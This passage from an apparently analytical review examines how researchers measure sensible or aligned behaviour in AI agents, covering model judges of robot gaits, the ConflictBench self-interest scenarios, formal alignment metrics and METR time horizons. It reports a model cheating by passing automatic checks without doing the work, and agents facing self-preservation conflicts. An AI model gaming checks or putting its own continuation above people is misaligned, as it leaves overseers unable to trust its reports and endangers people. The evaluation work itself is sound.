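RDA's alignment rate is based on one model's judgments. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) had both models and people judge a similar method. Like RDA, ROOT revises reward code based on videos, but it keeps a record of every earlier attempt and can return to a promising one. The team used it to teach simulated robots particular ways of moving, such as a four-legged robot that crawls sideways like a crab and a robot dog that trots, paces or canters.

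Three vision-language models scored the results from 1 to 5 for posture and for limb coordination. Each model received views of each run from the left, the right and above, along with simulator data such as whether the robot had fallen. ROOT averaged 4.14 over seven tasks, and the best of five earlier methods averaged 3.56.

The team also measured movement directly from the simulator. The table compares the two measures for ROOT and three of the earlier methods, all of which use language models to produce rewards.

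| Gait | Method | Model judges' mark | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot | Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Trot | LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Pace | ROOT | 4.50 | 78.4% |
| Pace | Language2Reward | 4.39 | 13.7% |
| Crab-crawl | ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Crab-crawl | Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |

In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. The judging models gave Language2Reward's trot almost the same mark as ROOT's, although their measured accuracies were 77 points apart. Sadikoglu and colleagues warn that movement can look plausible even when the feet touch the ground in the wrong pattern, so the models' marks cannot establish that the legs are coordinated correctly.

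The judges may be less wrong than the table suggests. For trotting and pacing, the accuracy is a product of four scores:

accuracy = 100 × survival × speed × contact × smoothness

The overall score is the product of four scores, so readers can't tell which one was low. A dog that trots perfectly but at a tenth of the requested speed would score close to zero, though a judge who marks only posture and coordination would be right to give it a 5. Publishing the contact score separately would show how often the judges really missed a wrong step. For the crab-crawl and the canter, the contacts are also estimates, because the program normally counts a foot as touching the ground when it is less than five centimetres above it.

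People compared videos for three of the tasks: the crab-crawl, a spider-like creep and the canter. They saw videos from ROOT and another method in random order, without the methods' names, and chose the one that better matched the description, or neither. They chose ROOT in 51% to 63% of these comparisons, depending on the task.

That lead is much smaller than the one in the models' scores, which put ROOT 0.7 to 1.5 points above the average of the other five methods on the same three tasks. Most people should notice a one-point gap on a five-point scale. Perhaps the models detected differences that people missed, or perhaps their scores exaggerated small ones. The paper does not report how often the models and people agreed about the same pair of videos, which would help show which explanation is right.

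The percentages also leave out ties. With W wins for ROOT and L losses, the formula is

preference = W / (W + L)

If 50 people compare two robots, ten might prefer the first, five the second, and 35 see no clear difference. The formula leaves out ties, so it gives the first robot 10 / 15 = 0.67, although only a fifth of the people preferred it. Counting each tie as half a win gives (10 + 17.5) / 50 = 0.55. The first score is also less certain because it uses only 15 votes. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 43% to 91%. The paper's text gives neither the number of raters nor the share of ties, so it is hard to know whether 63% means a clear preference.

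In the crab-crawl, people preferred ROOT over the other methods combined, even though Text2Reward's contacts were more accurate. Sadikoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that foot contacts don't capture everything people mean by crawling like a crab. They are probably right, but people can also miss a wrong contact when watching a video, as the judges did with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

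### Checking a judge against a hundred human labels

Unlike the two robot studies, *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often its judge agrees with people. Jiminy Cricket and the later MACHIAVELLI benchmark test ethical conduct in text games, and *ConflictBench* adds short generated videos to a text game. Its 150 scenarios set an agent's interests or its assigned task against people's interests. In one, an AI system supervising a factory can prevent an explosion only by diverting power in a way that destroys itself. The agents are existing language and vision-language models that follow written instructions, and the study did not train them with reinforcement learning.

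The benchmark's task success rate is the share of episodes that end well for people, which a program can check. Its alignment success rate also counts failed episodes in which the agent consistently put people first. GPT-5 makes that judgment from the agent's written reasoning and actions.

The team tested this judge on 100 randomly drawn trajectories labelled by two volunteers with graduate-level education. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89% of the trajectories, but its average recall, the share of each class it identified correctly, was only 80.7%.

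These and the other published figures fit a split of 75 trajectories in one class and 25 in the other, with GPT-5 right about 73 of the 75 and 16 of the 25. A judge that always gave the more common answer would have scored 75%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. With those numbers, chance would produce agreement of 66%, so

κ = (0.89 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.68

This matches the published value. GPT-5 was therefore much better than chance, but it got 9 of the 25 less common cases wrong. The paper does not state whether these 9 were misaligned agents that GPT-5 judged to be aligned, or aligned agents that it judged to be misaligned. A researcher who wants to use GPT-5 as a safety check needs to know which error it made.

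Zhao and colleagues call GPT-5 a reliable proxy for human evaluation in this setting. That seems reasonable for comparing average rates, but 89% accuracy is less reassuring for deciding whether a particular agent is safe. Accuracy on failed episodes alone may be lower if the 100 trajectories included many obvious successes.

The check also carries over poorly to most of the agents discussed so far. GPT-5 bases its verdict mainly on the agent's written reasons, and a policy that steers a boat or a robot dog produces no text. A model that judges written reasons well might not be able to judge movement reliably.

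### When similar models supply the reward and the verdict

An agent trained on a model's scores learns behavior that the model scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. If the model used to evaluate the agent makes the same mistakes, it will also give that behavior high scores.

Searching over many candidates makes this worse. For each humanoid task, RDA tries eight reward functions in each of five rounds, so it looks at 40 policies. Suppose GPT-5 badly overrates one policy in ten, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of the 40 is overrated is

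1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5%

The search keeps the policy with the highest score, so an overrated policy has a good chance of being kept. A judge would give most such policies lower scores if its errors were unrelated to the scorer's, but it would overrate them too if it shared those errors. Eureka's policies don't benefit from shared errors, because Eureka never selects policies by how they look.

Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge because GPT-5 had guided the search. This is better than using GPT-5 twice, but both models come from OpenAI and may well misread videos in similar ways. ROOT separated the roles further, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write reward functions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe the videos during the search, and Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.6V as the final judges. But Gemini and Gemma both come from Google. ROOT's judges were not told which method had produced a video,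 and they had to describe the movement before scoring it. During the search, ROOT instructs the language model to rely on the simulator's measurements when they conflict with a video's description.

The best evidence that these methods improve more than the scores given by models comes from measures that no model controls. In tests on two tasks, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate, which a program in the simulator determines, from 0.55 to 0.83. ROOT's results are similar. With the record of earlier attempts already removed, removing the feedback from videos as well lowered the judges' average mark on three tasks from 2.80 to 1.84 and the measured accuracy from 10.7% to 1.9%.

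The success rate doesn't distinguish between a thrown package and a carefully pushed one, so RDA's alignment rate relies only on GPT-4.1's judgment for that difference.

In *ConflictBench*, GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, judged the results and was one of the agents tested. It had the highest alignment success rate when the agents could see the videos, 75.6%, followed by GPT-4o with 64.9%. GPT-5 also led on task success, 70.1% to 60.9%, which the judge does not influence, so its lead did not come from favoring itself as judge. The judge's verdicts on failed episodes added 5.5 points to GPT-5's score but 7.4 to the score of Qwen3-VL-30B, a model from a different company. It is harder to rule out that GPT-5 did well because scenarios in its own style were easier for it to follow.

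Checking RDA's judge, GPT-4.1, against human ratings would take little time. The team's procedure produces 15 videos per task for each method, or 240 across its 16 tasks. At BASALT's pace of about five minutes per video, one person could rate 50 of them in a little over four hours. The ratings would show how often GPT-4.1 approves of a delivery that a person would not want repeated with their own package.

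## Formal definitions, and whose common sense counts

Researchers who count an agent's actions, ask judges about videos or ask a model for a score all rely on an idea of sensible behaviour that they usually don't write down. A few researchers have tried to define it with a formula, so that anyone could calculate the same score from the same behaviour. Their formulas compare the agent with an observer's expectations, people's values or the best possible choice. Each formula also needs an input that somebody has to supply.

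### Behaviour that an observer expects

People who work beside a robot expect it to behave in certain ways, and they may lose trust in it when it doesn't, even if its choice was better. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) uses "explicability" to mean how closely an agent's behaviour matches what an observer expects. In the paper's example, a drone has to cross heavy wind that the observer doesn't know about. The observer expects a nearly straight flight, which the wind makes impossible. The drone can follow a wide curve, which is more efficient, or zigzag along the straight line, which looks more like the expected flight.

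Gong and Zhang look for the policy that maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] − λD(p_A ‖ p_H)

The first part is the ordinary expected return. In the second part, p_A(τ) is the probability that the agent produces trajectory τ, and p_H(τ) is the probability that the observer gives to the same trajectory. The number λ sets how much the observer's expectations count. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

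D(p_A ‖ p_H) = Σ p_A(τ) ln(p_A(τ) / p_H(τ))

The explicability score is −D. It is 0 if the agent produces every trajectory exactly as often as the observer expects, and negative otherwise.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a building over ice or over sand. It grips ice well, so the ice route earns 10 and the slower sand route earns 8. The observer believes that robots slip on ice, and expects sand with 90% probability and ice with 10%. The scores below treat each route as one trajectory.

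| The robot's policy | Expected return | Explicability | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ice | 10 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | 7.70 |
| Always sand | 8 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | 7.89 |
| Sand 90% of the time | 8.2 | 0 | 8.20 |
| Sand 55% of the time | 8.9 | −0.41 | 8.49 |

A robot that always takes the sand scores slightly below perfect, because the observer expected ice in one run out of ten. The best policy with λ = 1 is in the last row, and it crosses the ice nearly half the time. This is odd if the aim is to avoid surprising people. The formula compares how often things happen over many runs, but an observer sees one delivery at a time and thinks each trip over the ice is a mistake.

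Gong and Zhang tested their method on simulated roads of ice and sand, with simulated observers who held this mistaken belief about ice. When sand only slowed the agent down, it took the sand to meet expectations, and its average return was 92.4 instead of the 93.3 earned by an agent that ignored the observer. When the agent could get stuck in the sand, it took the ice. (The paper's table gives explicability scores that are mostly around 90, although −D can never be above 0. They lie at or just below the average returns, so they may be totals that include the return.)

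Nobody can write down p_H for a real person, so Gong and Zhang show people two clips of the agent and ask which they expected more. A network learns a reward from these choices, much as in Christiano and colleagues' work, where people chose the better clip. The learned reward combines what the person believes about the environment with what they think the agent will do in it.

A person's expectations can be wrong, as a test in a driving simulator showed. A car in front brakes suddenly on a sleety road, where the agent's own brakes work badly and it is safer to change lanes. Fourteen people supplied the choices for training, and 12 of them expected the brakes to work well. Another 11 people then rated three agents from 1 to 10:

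- The explicable agent braked and then changed lanes. Its average rating was 7.6.
- An agent that had learned only from people's expectations braked and stayed in its lane, and came dangerously close to the car in front. It got 5.9.
- An agent that had learned only from the engineered reward changed lanes immediately. It got 5.0.

With 11 raters and standard deviations above 2, the difference between 5.9 and 5.0 could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the raters preferred the immediate lane change to the near-collision. They knew about the sleet, and common sense is supposed to cover everyday physics such as how well brakes work on it. An agent that matched these people's expectations perfectly would brake as if the road were dry, and in Gong and Zhang's method only the engineered reward prevents this.

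### Norms that lead to preferred states

Explicability also takes no account of whether the expected behaviour is good. If an observer expects delivery robots to push people aside, a robot that does so gets a high score. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, start from values instead. A value is a goal such as safety, and a norm is a rule about actions, such as "always drive slowly". They measure whether following the norm leads to states that people prefer:

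alignment of norm n with value v = average over all paths of (average over the steps of a path of R_v(s, s′))

A path is a sequence of states that can occur when the norm applies. R_v(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that gives how much better state s′ is than state s as far as the value v is concerned. (One passage in the paper defines R with the opposite sign, but its worked example uses this one.)

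In that example, a car can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. If the norm is to drive slowly, the car stays in the safe state, so the norm's alignment with safety is 0. If the norm is to drive fast when it is safe, the car may go from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and from there to an accident, a change of −0.4. The average for that path is −0.3. Barez and Torr average over four possible paths, which they don't list, and get about −0.22, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

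The formula gives the expected answer here but would often go wrong. It treats all paths as equally likely, so an accident counts the same whether it happens on every second trip or once in a million. Averaging over steps also means that an accident at the end of a long trip barely lowers the score. If the car makes 98 safe steps and then goes from safe to unsafe to an accident, its score is −0.6 / 100 = −0.006, which is almost perfect. A car that starts in the unsafe state and stays there scores 0, the same as a car that is always safe.

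The score also describes a norm rather than a trained agent, which may not follow that norm. A researcher could adapt the formula by averaging over the agent's recorded trajectories, which would also weight paths by how often the agent takes them. Barez and Torr suggest path probabilities as an extension and acknowledge that their proposal is empirically untested.

The preferences in R have to come from people, and the formula averages them when people differ. Suppose three neighbours rate switching a cleaning robot to night work at +0.6, +0.6 and −0.9. The average is +0.1, so the switch counts as an improvement. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would reject it because of the −0.9. Barez and Torr note that the choice between utilitarian and egalitarian methods can strongly affect the result, but their formula provides no basis for determining which is right.

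### A good choice, whatever people think

A third definition leaves people out. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how much an agent loses by not choosing the best action:

loss(s, a) = Q\*(s, a°) − Q\*(s, a)

Q\*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly from then on. The action a° has the highest value in that state. A perfectly rational action therefore has a loss of 0, and the agent's total loss is the sum of the losses along its trajectory.

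For the delivery robot, the ice route has a loss of 0 and the sand route has a loss of 2, so this measure ranks the two routes in the opposite order from explicability. The observer's opinion of ice does not affect the loss. In CoastRunners, if points are the reward, circling the lagoon is rational and leaving it to finish the race is a mistake.

Qian and colleagues mainly study the gap between an agent's losses in training and its losses after deployment. They trained agents on two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking, while the environment replaced 10% of the agents' actions with random ones, then tested them without this interference. A penalty on large network weights, a common way to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, reduced the gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. The results come from five training runs, and the 35.3 has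 a standard deviation of 22.9, so the effect in Taxi is uncertain.

A smaller gap is not necessarily a sign of better rationality, although the paper treats it as one. An agent that loses 50 in training and 50 after deployment has a gap of 0, but it chooses badly in both settings. The gap shows how well training losses predict later losses, so it has to be read alongside the losses themselves.

Q\* is also usually impossible to know outside small games. Qian and colleagues suggest using the learning algorithm's own estimate instead. But an agent that always picks the action it rates highest then has a loss of 0, even if its ratings are badly wrong. The theory accounts for this with an error term of 2Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the largest error in the estimates. Over 100 steps, errors of up to 1 could change the result by as much as 200.

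This measure requires a reward function that captures what people want, though it doesn't require an observer or a list of norms. If researchers had such a function, they would have much less need for a separate measure of common sense.

### How widely people share common sense

The other two definitions depend on people's expectations or preferences. If nearly everyone gave the same answers, it would matter little which people a researcher asked.

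Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tested how far this is true for statements. They collected 4,407 claims that somebody had presented as obvious or at least plausible, and recruited 2,046 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 50 randomly chosen claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people rated each claim.

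A claim's score has two parts. If p is the share of people who agree with it, then

consensus = 2 × |p − ½|

This is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The claim's "commonsensicality" is

√(consensus × awareness)

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", so consensus is 2 × (0.86 − 0.5), or about 0.73. Twenty-one of the 22 predicted that most people would agree, so awareness is 0.95, and the claim scores 0.83.

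The formula would also make claims about agents more precise. Klissarov and colleagues wrote that killing the pet in NetHack is "not intuitive for most humans". That is true whether 51% or 99% of players would spare the pet, but consensus is 0.02 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

Whiting and Watts also measured how many people share a whole set of beliefs, by finding the largest share of people, p, who gave the same answers on at least a share q of the claims. Nobody had rated all 4,407 claims, so they used a statistical model to predict the missing answers, and they analyzed a sample of 50 claims. In a presentation about the study, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu (2024) interprets the results as showing that about 8% of people agreed on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody on half of them. The true figures are probably lower, because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

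The share of people who accept every claim in a set shrinks quickly as the set grows, even when each claim is popular. If 90% of people accept each of 12 claims, and their answers to different claims are unrelated, only about 28% (0.9¹²) accept all 12. These figures therefore don't imply strong disagreement about every claim. Someone judging a robot in a kitchen also needs only the beliefs that matter there.

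The choice of claims also lowers agreement. According to Liu, 1,667 of the 4,407 claims came from news articles, political campaign emails and popular sayings, which people use to persuade each other. A list about falling cups and locked doors would probably have produced much more agreement. *Commonsensicality*, an article from Whiting and Watts's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (CSSLab), reports that plain factual statements about physical reality scored highest. It also reports little variation between demographic groups, such as people of different races or political views, so surveying one group separately may not raise agreement much.

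This suggests that researchers who study agents can be fairly confident about how people expect objects such as doors and cups to work, but should check what conduct people expect. The evidence is indirect because people in the study judged sentences, and their level of agreement may differ when they watch a robot act.

### Language models and the spread of human answers

Many tests of common sense in language models give each question one correct answer. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, cite audits in which new labellers contradicted up to a quarter of such answers. They therefore asked 35 language models the same two questions about the same 4,407 statements and compared the models with the people.

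A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which its opinion matches the majority's. Its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority opinion. The final score combines the two with the same square root as before. For instance, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, which lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score.

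The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the participants. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting result is that people's own scores varied widely, so a single "human level" is misleading.

A model's popularity with users was not clearly related to its score. For the 24 models that also had a rating from people's choices between chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.57, which is consistent with anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. This result does not support using pairwise preferences for one kind of behaviour as a substitute for agreement about common sense.

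Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace a group of people. They treated a 90% probability of "yes" from the model as 90% of an imaginary population agreeing, and calculated each statement's score in that population. The closest model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the scores from real people. Scores from two random halves of the real people had a correlation of 0.60 with each other.

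The gap between 0.43 and 0.60 probably understates how far the models fell short. Each half had only about 12 ratings per statement, but the researchers compared the models with the full sample, which had about 23. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for sample size, gives an estimate for two full samples:

2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

A good stand-in for people should therefore have done better than 0.60. The same calculation shows that some of the apparent disagreement among people is noise from small samples. Using more raters would reduce that noise but would not remove the real differences of opinion.

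This approach does not measure whether a belief is true. A person who correctly rejects a popular myth loses points for consensus but can still earn points for knowing that others believe it. Researchers could likewise ask people who judge agents to choose the better of two videos and then predict which one most other judges will choose. The two answers would distinguish judges with unusual tastes from those who misunderstood the task.

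### What an average rating hides

Studies that train agents on human values often average people's ratings, which discards their disagreement. In an earlier version of *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including honesty, fairness and difficulty. The researchers used the average of 20 people's ratings as the reward for a simple agent that chose actions from a list.

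Wynn and colleagues tested whether an agent learns human values more easily if it judges the similarity of actions as people do. The agent learned from 25 actions and then chose among another 25. A closer match with people's similarity judgments generally helped with both the learning and the later choices. For difficulty, however, it made no statistically significant difference on the new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, and that the difficulty ratings therefore reflected less of a shared notion than they had expected.

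That explanation is plausible, but the spread of the 20 ratings would be a more direct test. An average of 50 can mean that all 20 people chose 50, or that ten chose 0 and ten chose 100. The difference also matters for the morality ratings, because the study counts any action that scores below 50 as bad. If one person in the divided group switched from 100 to 0, the average would drop to 45 and the action would count as bad.

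The raters were English-speaking internet users from the United States. Wynn and colleagues warn against using their data as a benchmark for whether a model is safe or moral. The average of the raters' scores is a good reward for an experiment about learning, but it would be a poor measure of how people in general want an agent to behave.

### One model, three time horizons

Results can also depend on judgement when nobody rates anything for common sense. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its success rates.

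In June 2026 METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored its cheating.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, fails three, and cheats on three by getting past the automatic check without doing the work. Its success rate is then

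- 4 / 10 = 40% if cheating counts as failure
- 4 / 7 = 57% if the researcher leaves those runs out
- 7 / 10 = 70% if cheating counts as success.

The time horizon is the point where the success rate falls to 50%, so it is below 16 hours by the strictest rule and above 16 hours by the other two.

The two larger figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also doubtful because METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would make the curve more precise, but they would not determine how to count a cheat. An employer who plans to leave the model unsupervised should count cheating as failure, because the work has not been done. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating might prefer to leave out the runs in which it cheated, although it may have cheated mostly on tasks it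 could not solve. Counting cheating as success makes sense only for someone who cares about passing the check.

Somebody also has to decide which runs are cheating and which are merely clever, as with the robot arm that flipped its block.

### Can a single number measure common sense?

Knowledge of the world, grasp of the task and norms of conduct can vary separately, which is the basis of the case against combining them into a single number. Suppose agent A scores 90 for knowledge and 60 for conduct, and agent B scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, B leads by 77.5 to 75. If knowledge counts twice as much as conduct, A leads by 80 to 75. The agents' behaviour doesn't determine the weights, so the ranking depends partly on what the researcher considers important.

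The same problem affects explicability. If the delivery robot has to choose one route and keep to it, sand has the higher total only when λ is above 0.91. Gong and Zhang set λ by hand in their navigation tests, at values between 2.0 and 2.8, to show how their agent differed from others. Anyone proposing a general measure of common sense would have to justify the chosen value of λ, which Gong and Zhang did not need to do for their purpose.

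If the public chose the weights, a researcher would still have to decide whether to average their answers, follow the majority or protect the minority, because people disagree about many of the claims being weighted. A score presented as a measure of common sense in general would therefore reflect one group's priorities and one way of combining them, and most readers would see the score without seeing those choices.

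This is a strong argument against a universal score, but it does not rule out a narrower one with a clear group and task. For example, a hospital could measure how often a delivery robot blocks a doorway while someone is waiting, as judged by the nurses and porters who work there. Researchers could show the same 100 trips to several members of staff and report how often they agree, then check whether robots with worse scores also cause more complaints. If staff mostly agreed and worse scores went with more complaints, the measure would have good construct validity for that purpose, even if people elsewhere judged the robots differently. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about their own score, which researchers can recalculate for any population they survey.

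People who disagree about some matters of common sense may still agree about others. For example, people who argue about whether success is mostly a matter of showing up may all agree that a robot should not walk into a table.

A critic could answer that a narrow measure still leaves somebody out. The hospital's patients might object to things the staff no longer notice, such as a motor that wakes the patients at night. And a buyer with separate scores for doorways, noise and speed still has to weigh them against each other to choose one robot.

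If one robot is better than another on every measure, it is the better choice however the measures are weighted. Otherwise, the hospital could reject any robot that blocks a doorway on more than one trip in a hundred or wakes patients at night, and buy the fastest of the rest. The limits are still a matter of judgement, but staff and patients can see them and argue for different ones, which is much harder to do with a weighted average.
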